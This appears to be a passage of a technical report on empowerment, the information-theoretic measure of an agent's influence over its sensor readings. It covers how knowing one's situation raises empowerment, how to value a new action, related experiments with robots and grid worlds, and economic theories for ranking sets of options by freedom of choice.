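Σ p(c) E(c), where E(c) = max I(A; S | C = c).

The maximisation is separate for each situation, so the agent may choose its actions differently in each. In communications engineering, this is the capacity of a channel when sender and receiver both have side information about it, because the agent knows its situation both when it acts and when it interprets the result.

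The definition allows only contexts that the actions cannot affect. If the context included the final state of a lamp, that state would never vary within a given context, and a woman with a working switch would have a contextual empowerment of 0 bits.

### Two buttons with crossed wires

Suppose a woman works in many houses, each with the same panel of two buttons. With the usual wiring, the left button turns a lamp on and the right button turns it off. In half the houses the wires are crossed, so the buttons do the reverse. She can see the lamp but not the wiring.

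If she does not know which kind of house she is in, either button lights the lamp with probability one half. Her choice of button therefore does not change the lamp's odds in the averaged channel, and her context-free empowerment is 0 bits. If she knows the wiring, she can turn the lamp on or off in every house, so her contextual empowerment is 1 bit.

Now suppose that 90 per cent of the houses have the usual wiring. Her contextual empowerment is still 1 bit. In the averaged channel, each button has its usual effect nine times out of ten and the opposite effect once, so her context-free empowerment is

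1 − H(0.1) ≈ 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

A single house with a faulty relay that reverses one command in ten would give the same figure, because the averaged channel is the same. The woman could remove her uncertainty about the wiring by looking behind the panel, but she could not learn in advance what the relay will do next. Context-free empowerment therefore does not distinguish ignorance from noise. Similarly, if half of the houses have a blown fuse, the averaged channel is that of the lamp with a loose contact, which had a capacity of 0.32 bits. Contextual empowerment is 0.5 bits, the average of 1 bit in the houses with power and 0 bits in the others.

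Context-free empowerment also depends on what the final reading includes. Suppose each house has a wiring diagram next to the lamp, and the woman sees the diagram only after pressing a button. The lamp and the diagram together reveal which button she pressed, so even her context-free empowerment is 1 bit. Context may therefore add nothing to empowerment measured on the full later state, even when it would add 1 bit to empowerment measured on a narrower sensor reading.

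### Why contextual empowerment is never smaller

The proof starts with an agent that uses the same action probabilities in every situation, the ones that achieve the context-free capacity. The agent then learns the situation when it reads the outcome. The situation alone gives no information about the action, because the agent chose independently of it. Together with the outcome, it may help to identify the action, and it can't hurt, since the agent could always ignore it. The mutual information between action and outcome, averaged over the situations, is therefore at least as large as the context-free value.

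If the agent knows the situation before it acts, it can choose its action probabilities separately for each situation. It could still keep the old probabilities, so its best value in each situation is at least as high as before. Contextual empowerment is the average of these best values, so it cannot be smaller than context-free empowerment.

Salge and colleagues credit Capdepuy with a proof by Jensen's inequality, a general result about averages of curved functions. It implies that, for fixed action probabilities, averaging several channels into one never gives more mutual information than the channels have on average. The same reasoning covers an agent with partial knowledge, for example one that knows only whether it is in the north or the south of its world. If K is what it knows and R is the full state, then

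context-free empowerment ≤ E(K) ≤ E(R).

The inequality holds on average but not in every situation. Klyubin and colleagues overstate it when they write that the empowerment of a specific state is never smaller than the value for the whole distribution of states. A woman in a house with a blown fuse has 0 bits of empowerment, less than the context-free value of 0.32 bits.

### What the difference measures

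Contextual empowerment minus context-free empowerment is how much more influence, in bits, an agent has when it knows which state it is in. The difference is 1 bit when half the houses have crossed wires and 0.47 bits when a tenth do.

Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, separates two sources of this gain, which match the two steps of the proof. An agent that knows its situation can better tell the effects of its actions apart and can pick actions that suit the situation. In the crossed-wires example, the whole gain comes from telling effects apart, because pressing each button half the time is the best choice in every house.

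Another example contains both kinds of gain. Suppose a television has two control panels with sixteen buttons each, and each button calls up one of the same sixteen channels. Only one panel is connected, with either equally likely, and a button on the other panel leaves the screen blank. The woman may press one button. If she never learns which panel is connected, half of her presses on average leave the screen blank, and her context-free empowerment is 2 bits. If she learns it only afterwards, she can infer from a blank screen that she used the disconnected panel, and the value rises to 3 bits. If she knows beforehand, she can produce any of the sixteen channels or a blank screen, which gives log₂ 17 ≈ 4.09 bits.

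Knowing beforehand which panel is connected adds 2.09 bits of empowerment, even though it is only 1 bit of information. If the agent learns the situation only after acting, in time to interpret the outcome, this adds at most the uncertainty about the situation, which is 1 bit here. That limit doesn't apply when the agent learns the situation before acting, because the knowledge can let it use many actions whose effects would otherwise have been uncertain.

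### What an agent can know about its situation

Klyubin and colleagues distinguish an objective context, which is the true state of the world, from a subjective one, which includes at most what the agent can infer from the complete record of its past actions and sensor readings. The two coincide if the sensor reads the full state.

This limit can be anywhere between the context-free value and the value for the true state. Suppose the woman stays in one house, where the wiring is equally likely to be normal or crossed, and presses a button once a day. If the wiring never changes, she learns it from her first press and has 1 bit from then on. If someone resets it at random every night, her history is useless and she has 0 bits, although an observer who could see the wires would still calculate 1 bit from the objective context. If the wiring changes on one night in ten, she can infer today's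 wiring from yesterday's result with 90 per cent reliability, and her empowerment is 0.53 bits.

A complete history soon becomes too long to use. With two buttons and two lamp states, each press multiplies the number of possible histories by four, giving over a million after ten presses. Most of this detail is irrelevant. Salge and colleagues define an optimal context as the one with the least entropy among those that give the same empowerment as the full state. In the example, this context records only the current wiring.

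To approximate such a context, Klyubin and colleagues proposed a context automaton, a machine with a small fixed number of internal states. After every action, a fixed rule sets the machine's next state based on its current state, the action and the resulting sensor reading. Two states are enough for the two buttons. The machine enters one state whenever a button has its usual effect and the other whenever it has the opposite effect, and this state is the context for the next press.

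The best rule raises contextual empowerment furthest above the context-free value. An agent can estimate both from its own actions and readings, so it can search for a good rule without anyone telling it which features of the world matter.

### The robot and the book

Klyubin and colleagues tried this on a Sony AIBO robot dog lying on a desk. Every two seconds it tilted its head to a random angle. Just before the next movement, an infrared sensor in its head measured the distance to whatever was in front of it. The sensor had a range of less than a metre and was noisy, partly because of reflections from the desk. Every 200 actions, the experimenters put a book in front of the robot for 100 actions. The run lasted 1,000 actions.

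The book changed how the angle of the head affected the measured distance, so knowing whether the book was there could raise the robot's empowerment. The robot received no direct information about the book. Klyubin and colleagues used an evolutionary search on the recorded angles and distances to look for the two-state automaton with the highest contextual empowerment. They repeated the search for all 196 combinations of 2 to 15 bins for the angle and 2 to 15 for the distance.

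| Context | Range of empowerment across the combinations |
|---|---|
| None | 0.52 to 2.03 bits |
| True presence or absence of the book | 0.61 to 2.15 bits |
| State of the best automaton | 0.56 to 2.15 bits |

Where knowing about the book increased empowerment significantly, the search generally found an automaton that achieved nearly the same gain. The automaton's state then served as an indirect sensor for the book. Klyubin and colleagues call this a rudimentary kind of meaning, because the robot's own data produced a distinction that matched one in the outside world. By this standard, a book matters to the robot only if it changes how the robot's actions affect its readings.

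The experiment demonstrates the principle under favourable conditions. The book was the only outside factor that the experimenters varied, and they allowed the automaton exactly two states. They used a single recording both to fit the automata and to calculate all the results, including the automata's scores. With 15 bins for each variable and two contexts, there are 450 combinations to estimate from 1,000 observations. Estimates of mutual information from so little data tend to be too high, and splitting the data by context makes this worse, so even an irrelevant context could appear to add something. The search penalised accidental correlations between the automaton's state and the robot's next action, but this doesn't remove the bias.

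### Sensors evolved for different places

Context matters to the design of a body as well as to its use. In the same paper, Klyubin and colleagues evolved sensors for an agent on an infinite grid with a signal source at the centre. The signal's strength fell with the square of the distance. At each step, the agent could stay put or move to one of the four neighbouring cells. Its sensor consisted of sampling points at fixed positions relative to its body and reported only which point received the strongest signal.

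A sensor's score was the agent's 4-step empowerment from a given starting cell, minus 0.001 for each sampling point. A sensor could have at most 20 points, all within a 21-by-21-cell square centred on the agent. Each search began with five random sensors. In every generation, the five sensors each produced five offspring, with points added or deleted, and the best five of the parents and offspring survived. Klyubin and colleagues ran the search at least ten times for each starting cell, with 1,000 generations per run.

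For agents starting up to 11 cells from the source, the best sensors were blobs, compact clusters of sampling points that registered roughly where the agent was relative to the source. From 12 cells onwards, the best sensors were arcs, curved lines of points that registered only the direction of the source. This was probably because sampling points could be at most 10 cells to either side of the agent, so an agent far away could not surround the source with them. Arcs also appeared in the evolving populations at shorter distances, but they scored lower than blobs there.

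An earlier, 2005 version of the experiment by Klyubin and colleagues reports empowerment in bits. The agent can reach 41 cells in four steps, which would give 5.36 bits if it could tell them all apart. With the best sensor, its empowerment at the source was 4.32 bits, which is log₂ 20, the most that 20 sampling points can provide. When it started 20 cells east and 20 cells north of the source, its empowerment was 2.81 bits, equivalent to about seven distinguishable outcomes, even though it could still reach 41 cells.

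Klyubin and colleagues also evolved sets of actions for a fixed sensor that registered the direction of the source in 16 sectors. The agent could have up to ten actions, each a jump of at most four cells horizontally and vertically. Near the source, four actions were enough for empowerment to reach the sensor's maximum of 4 bits. An agent starting 20 cells to the east could not get past the source in four jumps, and its highest empowerment was 2.81 bits, which it reached with only two or three actions. When they allowed longer jumps, empowerment was 4 bits in all six places they tested.

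Each search optimised a body for one starting cell, so each result is specialised for that cell. An animal usually has one body for many places, so the best body depends on how often it is in each. As an invented example, suppose a blob sensor gives 4.3 bits near the source and 2 bits far away, while an arc gives 3.2 bits in both. The blob has the higher average only if the animal spends more than about 52 per cent of its time near the source.

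Klyubin and colleagues give a more familiar example, eyes in a dark habitat. If sensors use resources and there is never any light, selection for empowerment removes the eyes. If the animal can produce a flash that it can see, selection keeps both the eyes and the flash, whether or not seeing the flash is useful. The eyes contribute to empowerment because the flash gives the animal another outcome to control.

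### Where the probabilities of situations come from

Both averages require p(c), the probability of each situation. Context-free empowerment uses it to mix the channels, while contextual empowerment uses it to weight each capacity. Neither formula specifies how to obtain p(c), which depends partly on the agent's own behaviour.

Suppose a woman overloads a circuit so often that the fuse is blown half the time. Her contextual empowerment at the light switch is 0.5 bits and her context-free empowerment is 0.32 bits. If she stops overloading the circuit and the fuse is blown only a tenth of the time, the values rise to 0.9 and 0.76 bits, even though the switch and the lamp are the same. An agent's policy does not affect the capacity in a given state, but it affects how often the agent visits each state, and therefore the average. Two agents with identical bodies in identical worlds can therefore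 have different average empowerment if they behave differently.

Agents that seek empowerment make use of this dependence. Chen and Prokopenko (2024), in *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality*, explain that such an agent has to distinguish between states of its environment in order to decide what to do, and that context-free empowerment does not do so. The rule that the cart-pole controller followed amounts to taking the action a with the highest value of

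Σ p(w′ | w, a) E(w′), summed over the possible next states w′,

where w is the present state. This is contextual empowerment with weights that depend on the action.

Someone who compares two bodies or two environments has to choose a probability for each situation. Probabilities based on a record of where the agent has been reflect its past habits, while equal probabilities may give weight to many situations that never occur. An old record can also mislead after the body changes. An animal that evolves a sensor for faint signals may begin to feed in places it used to avoid, and probabilities measured before the change would give those places almost no weight.

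## Whether an action can be valued without knowing the agent's situations

Someone who buys a tool, or builds a gripper into a robot, gains an action without knowing exactly when it will be useful. The corkscrew in the 2013 survey by Salge, Glackin and Polani adds nothing to its owner's present empowerment when no bottle is within reach. Any value it has must come from the empowerment it adds on average across situations, which depends on how often bottles turn up. It is unclear how much anyone can say about the corkscrew's value without knowing that frequency.

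To make the question exact, let A be the agent's repertoire, the set of actions available to it, and let E(A, c) be its empowerment in situation c. The worth of a new action b in that situation is the rise in empowerment it brings:

w(b, c) = E(A + b, c) − E(A, c).

Its overall worth is the average over situations,

W(b) = Σ p(c) w(b, c).

This is the rise in contextual empowerment, so it applies to an agent that knows its situation when it acts. It also holds p(c) fixed, which assumes that the new action does not change where the agent goes. The derivations that follow were worked out for this report by applying standard results on channel capacity to this definition. They are not published findings about empowerment.

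### What holds whatever the probabilities

The worth of an action is never negative. Capacity is a maximum over action probabilities, and an agent that gains b can always give it a probability of 0 and keep the empowerment it had. (The weight of a tool or the time spent learning to use it would have to be subtracted separately.)

Worth also has an upper limit. An agent with E bits of empowerment has 2 to the power E effective options, and over a single step one extra action can raise that number by at most 1. It does so when its outcomes never coincide with those of the other actions. The worth of b in any situation is therefore at most

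log₂(1 + 2^(−E)).

Adding one action can raise an agent's one-step empowerment by at most 1 bit if the agent had no influence before, 0.58 bits if it had 1 bit, and 0.17 bits if it had 3. Over several steps the limit is higher, because one new action creates many new action sequences.

An action adds nothing to empowerment if its outcome probabilities are a mixture of those of existing actions. With the loose-contact lamp, "off" always gives darkness and "on" gives light half the time. If a woman discovers that pressing the switch gently gives light 30 per cent of the time, she could already get the same odds by choosing "on" with probability 0.6 and "off" with probability 0.4. Replacing every gentle press with this lottery doesn't change how often the lamp lights overall. Knowing whether she chose "on" or "off" also leaves no more uncertainty about the lamp, on average, than knowing only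 that she pressed gently. The replacement therefore cannot reduce the mutual information between her action and the lamp's state, so the capacity is the same without the gentle press.

### A test for whether an action adds anything

An action can be worthless without being a mixture, so a complete test needs something more. Let q*(s) be the average outcome probabilities once the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm has converged. Every action in use then differs from that average by the same amount, its divergence, which equals the capacity, and no unused action has a higher one. The divergence of a new action b is

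D(b) = Σ p(s | b) log₂ [ p(s | b) / q*(s) ], summed over the outcomes.

In one step, b raises the capacity exactly when D(b) is greater than the current capacity.

The proof rests on an identity. For any action probabilities p(a) over the enlarged repertoire,

I(A; S) = Σ p(a) D(a) − D(q ‖ q*),

where q is the distribution of outcomes that those probabilities produce, and the last term is its divergence from q*, which is never negative. If no action has a divergence above the old capacity, the weighted average of the divergences cannot exceed it either, so b adds nothing. If D(b) is above the old capacity, the agent can shift a small probability ε from its old actions to b. The first term then rises in proportion to ε, while the term subtracted grows only with ε², so the mutual information increases if ε is small enough.

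If b can produce an outcome that no existing action can, q* is 0 for that outcome and D(b) is infinite. Adding such an action always increases empowerment, though perhaps very little if the outcome is rare.

Suppose a panel has a red, a green and a blue lamp, and each press of a button lights exactly one of them. The first button lights red 80 per cent of the time and each of the other two 10 per cent of the time. The second does the same for green. By symmetry, the best probabilities for pressing the two buttons are equal. The capacity is then 0.45 bits, and q* is 0.45 for red, 0.45 for green and 0.10 for blue. A third button lights red 40 per cent of the time, green 40 per cent and blue 20 per cent. It is not a mixture of the first two, because any mixture of them would light blue 10 per cent of the time. But its divergence from q* is only 0.06 bits, which is less than the capacity, so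 adding it doesn't raise the capacity. If red and green remained equally likely, the third button would raise the capacity only if it lit blue more than about 40 per cent of the time.

The test shows whether adding an action raises the capacity, but not by how much. The rise is at most D(b) minus the old capacity, and it can be well below that limit. Suppose the woman with the loose contact learns that a firm press always lights the lamp. Light has a probability of 0.2 under q*, so the firm press has a divergence of log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, which is 2 bits above the old capacity of 0.32. The new capacity is 1 bit, so the actual rise is 0.68 bits. Finding the exact rise requires running the algorithm again with the new action included.

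With a longer horizon, the same test applies to each new sequence that contains b, and b adds something if at least one sequence passes.

The test doesn't require p(c), the probability of each situation, because it deals with one situation at a time. An action has positive overall worth if it passes in at least one situation that can occur, and zero worth otherwise. Determining whether an action has any worth therefore requires only a list of the situations that can occur, but calculating how much it has requires their probabilities.

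### The key and the boat

A designer with room for one more tool needs to rank the options. Action b ranks at least as high as b′ under every probability distribution p(c) over situations only if b adds at least as much as b′ in every situation. If b′ adds more in even one situation, it ranks higher whenever p(c) puts enough probability on that situation.

Sometimes this dominance is easy to establish. For example, a worn key might open the same locks as a sound one but slip one time in ten, leaving the door shut. In every situation, using the worn key gives the same distribution of outcomes as using the sound key nine times in ten and waiting otherwise. The worn key would therefore add nothing for someone who had the sound one, so the sound key is worth at least as much wherever the two are used.

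Tools for different purposes rarely dominate one another. Suppose a traveller meets locked doors and rivers, and can only wait at either without a tool. At a door, a key lets her choose whether to stay or go through, which adds 1 bit. At a river, using the key has the same result as waiting, so it adds 0 bits. A boat adds 1 bit at a river and 0 at a door. If 80 per cent of the obstacles are doors, the key is worth 0.8 bits on average and the boat 0.2. If 10 per cent are doors, the key is worth 0.1 bits and the boat 0.9. If the frequency of doors is unknown, each tool could be worth anything from 0 to 1 bit.

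How common doors must be for the key to rank higher depends on how much each tool adds. If the boat could take her to any of three landing places, counted as three separate actions, she would have four possible outcomes at a river, and the boat would be worth 2 bits there. The key would then rank higher only if more than two thirds of the obstacles were doors.

These results also depend on the traveller recognising which obstacle is in front of her. An action that is worthless in every situation can still be valuable to an agent that does not know which situation it is in. In the houses with two buttons, where half have crossed wires, suppose the woman gains a third button that lights the lamp in every house. It duplicates the left button in some houses and the right button in others, so its worth in each house is 0. But if she does not know the wiring, she cannot tell which button it duplicates.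 The original two buttons then give her 0 bits of context-free empowerment, and the third raises this to 0.32 bits. When an agent does not know its situation, the mixture argument works only if the same mixture matches the new action in all situations.

### What else the agent can do

An action's worth depends on the rest of the repertoire even when the situation is fixed. Suppose a woman in a dark room can at first only wait. A switch that lights a lamp adds 1 bit. A second switch for the same lamp adds 0. If the second switch instead starts a fan, and she can press only one, she has three distinct outcomes and the second switch adds

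log₂ 3 − 1 ≈ 0.58 bits.

A fourth distinct outcome would add 0.42 bits. In a single step without noise, an action's value can only shrink as the agent gains other actions, because one of them may lead to the same outcome and because each new distinct outcome adds fewer bits than the last.

Two switches for the same lamp are substitutes. The first one an agent gets adds 1 bit of empowerment, and the second adds none. Once the agent has both, losing either one leaves its empowerment unchanged, but losing both reduces it by 1 bit. A designer who removed every action whose loss, on its own, made no difference could therefore remove both switches and leave the agent unable to control the lamp.

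Other actions are complements, worth more together than separately. Suppose the woman stands at a locked door with a key on the floor, looks two steps ahead, and counts only whether the door ends up open. Neither picking up the key nor turning it adds anything without the other. With both actions she can open the door or leave it shut, which gives her 1 bit. These values again depend on the choice of sensor. If she also counts whether she is holding the key, picking it up is worth 1 bit by itself, and turning it then adds 0.58 bits.

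Noise can make actions complements within a single step. Suppose her only action is a button that leaves the lamp on or off at random. Adding either a switch that reliably turns it off or one that reliably turns it on raises her empowerment from 0 to 0.32 bits. Adding both raises it to 1 bit, so the second switch added is worth 0.68 bits.

Sensors and actions can also complement each other. In the dark habitat, an animal's eyes and its flash each add nothing without the other.

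Giving each action a single value can hide these relations between actions. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides a joint gain by averaging each member's contribution over all the orders in which the members could have joined. It assigns half a bit to each of the two lamp switches, and half a bit each to picking up the key and turning it. Yet the woman loses the whole bit if she can no longer turn the key, and nothing if one lamp switch breaks.

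### Scoring actions by their share

Most empowerment research values states and treats the repertoire as given. Anthony (2017), in *Self-Motivated Composition of Strategic Action Policies*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Hertfordshire, extends the measure to the actions themselves. His score for an action is its contribution to the mutual information,

I(a; S) = p(a) Σ p(s | a) log₂ [ p(s | a) / p(s) ], summed over the outcomes.

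When the action probabilities achieve capacity, these contributions add up to the agent's empowerment, and each action's score is its probability times the capacity.

This score is a share of the agent's existing empowerment, which differs from how much empowerment the agent would lose without the action. The table shows both quantities for the woman in the dark room, who can wait or press one switch.

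| Repertoire | Share of each switch | Loss if that switch breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting and one lamp switch | 0.50 bits | 1 bit |
| Waiting and two switches for the same lamp | 0.25 bits | 0 bits |
| Waiting, a lamp switch and a fan switch | 0.53 bits | 0.58 bits |

The figure of 0.25 bits in the second row holds if the duplicate switches split their joint probability equally, but any other split would achieve the same capacity. Anthony recognised that both redundancy and noise lower an action's share, and he first used the score to select a few action sequences from many. In a grid world with four moves and a horizon of six steps, his method grouped 4,096 sequences by their outcomes and kept four. It usually kept sequences whose final squares no other sequence could reach. These led to the edges of the reachable area, often through a doorway. The method dropped sequences that ended in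 the middle because many others ended there too.

Keeping only a few sequences also made longer horizons practical. Anthony built 15-step sequences in three rounds of five steps, keeping 16 sequences after each round, so he examined 33,792 sequences instead of about a billion. But the method still scored sequences only by how distinctive their outcomes were, so one that ended in a trap could score as high as one that left the agent with many options.

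His remedy, soft-horizon empowerment, considers sequences of n actions together with everything the agent could do in m further steps. The agent groups the initial sequences by how much their possible futures overlap and treats each group as a strategy. Within each group, it picks the initial sequence whose continuations together account for the largest share of the empowerment over all n + m steps. The score is still a share, but it now depends on where the action leads.

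The second stretch made a clear difference in a game modelled on Pac-Man, in which three ghosts hunted the player and the program had no instruction to survive. Anthony ran 100 games from each of three starting positions for each setting. Without the second stretch, planning further ahead did not help, and the ghosts easily caught the player. With it, the player fled and generally survived longer as m increased.

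Changing m could also reverse a preference. In a puzzle where a box blocked a doorway, the program chose two of the 256 possible four-move sequences. With m = 3, about 95 per cent of the final positions had the box either beside the doorway or pushed into it. With m = 5, the player left the box alone and stood next to it in 93 per cent of cases. From there it could still push the box either way, and its empowerment was 5.25 bits, compared with 4.95 if it had cleared the doorway at once.

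In another test, the player stood on a wall between two rooms and had to choose two moves. When the rooms were identical, it jumped into each about half the time. Anthony then gave the eastern room a 50 per cent chance, in each run, of having its directions rearranged, so that a move north might go south. The player chose the western room in all 1,000 runs, while a simpler program that only counted reachable squares showed little change. The score therefore responds to loss of control, but here the player lost control because it did not know how the directions were arranged. The arrangement was fixed within each run, so a player that knew it would have had as much control in the eastern room as in the western one.

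Anthony assumed that the agent fully observes its state and already has a model of what its actions do, and he left the role of context to future work. Like w(b, c), each of his scores therefore applies to an action in one known state, and none measures what the action is worth to an agent that will meet many situations.

### When actions change the situations

The formula for overall worth ignores that real agents use new abilities to reach new places and to change the places they are in. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, put empowerment-seeking agents into a simulated, Minecraft-inspired world of blocks. Agents with different bodies rearranged the blocks into visibly different worlds. When there were hazards, an agent first secured its survival and then made its surroundings more accessible. An agent that can move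 blocks therefore meets different situations from one that cannot, which may change how much its other abilities are worth.

This can make a bad ranking look well supported. Suppose the traveller can carry either the key or the boat. With the key she stays in town, where 80 per cent of the obstacles are doors. With the boat she follows the river, where 10 per cent are doors. Based on a record she keeps in town, the key is worth 0.8 bits and the boat 0.2. Based on one she keeps on the river, the key is worth 0.1 bits and the boat 0.9. Each record favours the tool she already carries. A fair comparison values each tool using the frequencies she would meet while carrying it, which gives 0.8 bits for the key and 0.9 for the boat.

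If gaining an action changes how often an agent is in each situation, it can lower the agent's average empowerment. Suppose a woman spends all her time in a workshop where she has eight distinct options, which give her 3 bits of empowerment. A new chute to the cellar adds a ninth option and raises her empowerment in the workshop to 3.17 bits. But if she uses the chute so often that she spends half her time in the cellar, where she has only 1 bit, her average falls to about 2.1 bits.

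The chute does no harm if she ignores it. More generally, if an agent always follows the policy with the highest long-run average empowerment, a new action cannot lower that average, because the agent can still follow the old policy. But this answers the question only for an agent that cares only about empowerment. For any other agent, the probability of each context, p(c), depends on what the agent wants to do, which the measure was designed to leave out.

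### Ways to supply the missing probabilities

A cautious designer might value each tool by the least it adds in any situation. This is 0 for both the key and the boat, as it is for any tool that is useless somewhere. The lowest empowerment across situations is a little more informative. It is 0 with the key alone or the boat alone and 1 bit with both, so it favours repertoires that include a useful tool for every situation. But if the situations include even one sealed room where no tool works, the minimum is 0 for every repertoire.

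Bounds on the probabilities can be enough to rank the key and the boat. If the designer knows only that doors make up between 60 and 90 per cent of the obstacles, the key is worth between 0.6 and 0.9 bits and the boat between 0.1 and 0.4, so the key is worth more anywhere in that range. If the range were 40 to 90 per cent, the designer couldn't tell which was worth more.

Another approach is a broad prior, which spreads probability over every situation the designer can think of. The result depends on how the designer divides these situations into categories. With equal weight on doors and rivers, the key and the boat are each worth 0.5 bits. If the designer lists wooden, iron and glass doors separately, doors get three quarters of the weight and the key is worth 0.75 bits, although the world is the same. A broad prior is useful for finding tools that work in many kinds of situation, but choosing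 its categories involves judging which situations are likely.

Learned frequencies avoid this problem, because the counts for three kinds of door add up to the count for all doors. An agent can also learn which distinctions matter, as Klyubin and colleagues showed with the robot dog and the book. The circularity did not arise there because the experimenters decided when the book was present, but it would arise for an agent that moves around.

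Learned frequencies can also be wrong by chance. If 55 per cent of obstacles are doors, a record of 100 independent obstacles will show more rivers than doors about 13 per cent of the time. Rare situations are even harder to learn about, because there is a 90 per cent chance that a record of 1,000 situations will not include one that occurs once in 10,000. An action that helps only in that situation would then appear to be worth nothing.

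Evolution can be seen as a slow way of learning frequencies, with the same weakness. Salge and colleagues point out that a drive can spread through a population because it helps on average, then become harmful when circumstances change.

Valuing a new action b requires knowing its effects in each situation, p(s | b, c), as well as the situations themselves. An agent that has never had b has no record of those effects, even if its record of situations is perfect. Anthony notes that an agent has to try an unfamiliar option before including it in its model, and that trying it may do irreversible harm.

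## How economists rank sets of options

The value of an option depends on the situations a person will face and what she will want in them. Economists and philosophers studied uncertainty about future wants before anyone defined empowerment. They call the options open to a person her opportunity set, or menu, and asked whether one menu can give her more freedom than another regardless of which option she chooses.

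Traditional welfare economics values a set of options by the best one in it. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, illustrates the problem with this rule using the example of Jill, a graduate whose favourite occupation is civil engineering. Under the rule, Jill is no better off with a broad range of careers to choose from than if she could only become a civil engineer.

### Counting the options

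In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proposed three axioms for ranking sets of options. Their ranking uses no information about preferences because they treated freedom as valuable in itself, not as a means to a better outcome.

1. **No choice:** all menus with a single option give the same freedom, however good or bad the option is.
2. **Some choice:** a menu of two options gives more freedom than either option alone.
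3. **Independence:** adding the same new option to two menus does not change how they compare, and neither does removing an option that both contain.

The only ranking that satisfies all three is by number of options, so a menu with more options gives more freedom, and menus with the same number give equal freedom.

In Foster's proof, the no-choice axiom makes a menu with only tea equal in freedom to a menu with only cola. Adding the same option to both menus preserves their ranking, so tea and milk equal cola and milk. Milk alone also equals juice alone, so adding cola to both makes cola and milk equal to cola and juice. Tea and milk therefore equal cola and juice. Exchanging options one at a time in this way makes any two menus of the same size equal. Tea and milk rank above tea alone, and adding further options to both preserves that order, so each extra option increases freedom. A menu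 of five options therefore ranks above any menu of four, because removing one of the five leaves a menu equal to the four.

Pattanaik and Xu call counting the options a "naive principle". Anyone who rejects this principle has to reject at least one of the axioms, so their theorem is more useful for testing the axioms than for recommending the principle.

### Near-identical options and terrible ones

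Suppose a café sells juice and two colas, A and B, that taste almost the same. Counting options ranks a menu of both colas equal to a menu of cola A and juice. But someone who thinks that juice alone and cola B alone give equal freedom may still feel that adding cola A to the juice increases freedom more than adding it to cola B, which contradicts the independence axiom.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen raised a different objection, that three terrible options do not give as much freedom as three good ones. The most natural axiom for him to reject is the no-choice axiom. A defender of the axiom could reply that a person with only terrible options is worse off but no less free, which makes this a disagreement about what freedom means. Sen's approach to welfare focuses on people's real freedom to do and be what they value and have reason to value, so the quality of the options has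 to count.

Foster weakened the theorem's axioms to see which other rankings became possible. If adding a second option need not increase freedom but cannot reduce it, the only other possible ranking treats all menus as equal. If he also drops the part of the independence axiom about removing options, a ranking can count options up to a limit and ignore any beyond it. With a limit of three, for example, ten options give no more freedom than three. All these rankings ignore what the options are, and Foster concludes that the no-choice axiom is the main source of the result.

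The two colas are also a counterexample to the other part of the independence axiom, about adding options, which he regards as uncontroversial. Juice and cola B are tied, but adding cola A to each breaks the tie. Dropping only the no-choice axiom would therefore not be enough. A count that gave each option its own weight could rank good options above terrible ones, but it would still count both colas in full.

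### Flexibility and unknown future tastes

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered a person who chooses a menu now and an option from it later. He assumed that she never prefers a menu to a larger one that contains it. He also assumed that if adding certain options to a menu makes no difference to her, adding them still makes no difference after the menu has grown in other ways. He proved that such a person acts as if she valued a menu x at

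V(x) = Σ max U(b, s),

where the maximum is over the options b in x and the sum is over states s. A state here is a possible future taste, not a condition of the world, and U(b, s) is how much she would value option b if she had that taste.

Suppose a woman is choosing a restaurant for next week and doesn't know whether she will want something light or something filling.

| Dish | Value if she wants something light | Value if she wants something filling |
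|---|---|---|
| Fish | 3 | 0 |
| Steak | 1 | 2 |
| Soup | 2 | 1 |

Each dish alone is worth 3. A menu of fish and steak is worth 3 + 2 = 5, because she can have the fish if she wants something light and the steak if she wants something filling. Flexibility is valuable in this model only because she is uncertain about what she will want. If she knew that she would want something light, adding steak to a menu of fish would not raise its value.

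Fish and soup are worth only 3 + 1 = 4. Adding fish therefore adds more value to a menu of steak than to a menu of soup, although steak and soup are worth the same alone. This violates the independence axiom in the same way as the cola example does. Soup adds nothing to a menu that already has fish and steak, since one of those is better than soup whatever she turns out to want. Similarly, a second cola adds nothing unless she might have a taste for which it is better than everything else on the menu. Kreps's formula also accommodates Sen's objection, because terrible options have low values in every state.

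However, the formula requires a list of possible tastes and a value for each option under each taste. Kreps's theorem derives both from the person's own ranking of menus, so it cannot help a designer who does not have that ranking. The theorem shows that someone who is unsure what she will want can still rank menus consistently, but it does not show that anyone can value a menu without some idea of what its owner might want.

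### Different tastes behind the same choices

Even a complete ranking of menus does not determine the states, which here are a person's possible tastes. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) showed this in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, using the example of a person who always prefers the longer of two menus. With three dishes, two different sets of possible tastes explain her ranking equally well.

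| Dish | Explanation 1, three tastes | Explanation 2, three tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Fish | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Steak | 1, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 1 |
| Soup | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 2 |

Under explanation 1, any single dish is worth 4, any pair 5 and all three 6. Under explanation 2, the values are 3, 5 and 6. Both give the counting rule, but they have no taste in common, because in explanation 1 she always has one favourite and is indifferent between the other two dishes, while in explanation 2 she is never indifferent.

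Dekel and colleagues separated such explanations by allowing menus to include lotteries. Suppose a menu offers two items, fish and a coin toss between steak and soup, and the restaurant adds a coin toss between fish and steak. If a lottery is worth the average value of its outcomes, the menu is worth 5 with or without the new item under explanation 1. Under explanation 2, the new item raises the menu's value from 4.5 to 5 because it is the best item for one of her possible tastes. Her choice between the two menus therefore shows which explanation is wrong.

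They proved that the set of possible tastes is essentially unique if the person values lotteries in this way whatever her taste turns out to be. Besides some technical conditions, this requires only that she gains nothing from being able to toss a coin between items already on the menu. They also allowed for people who sometimes prefer a smaller menu, for example to avoid temptation. In a later correction, Dekel, Lipman and colleagues (2007) strengthened the axioms behind two of the paper's three versions of the formula.

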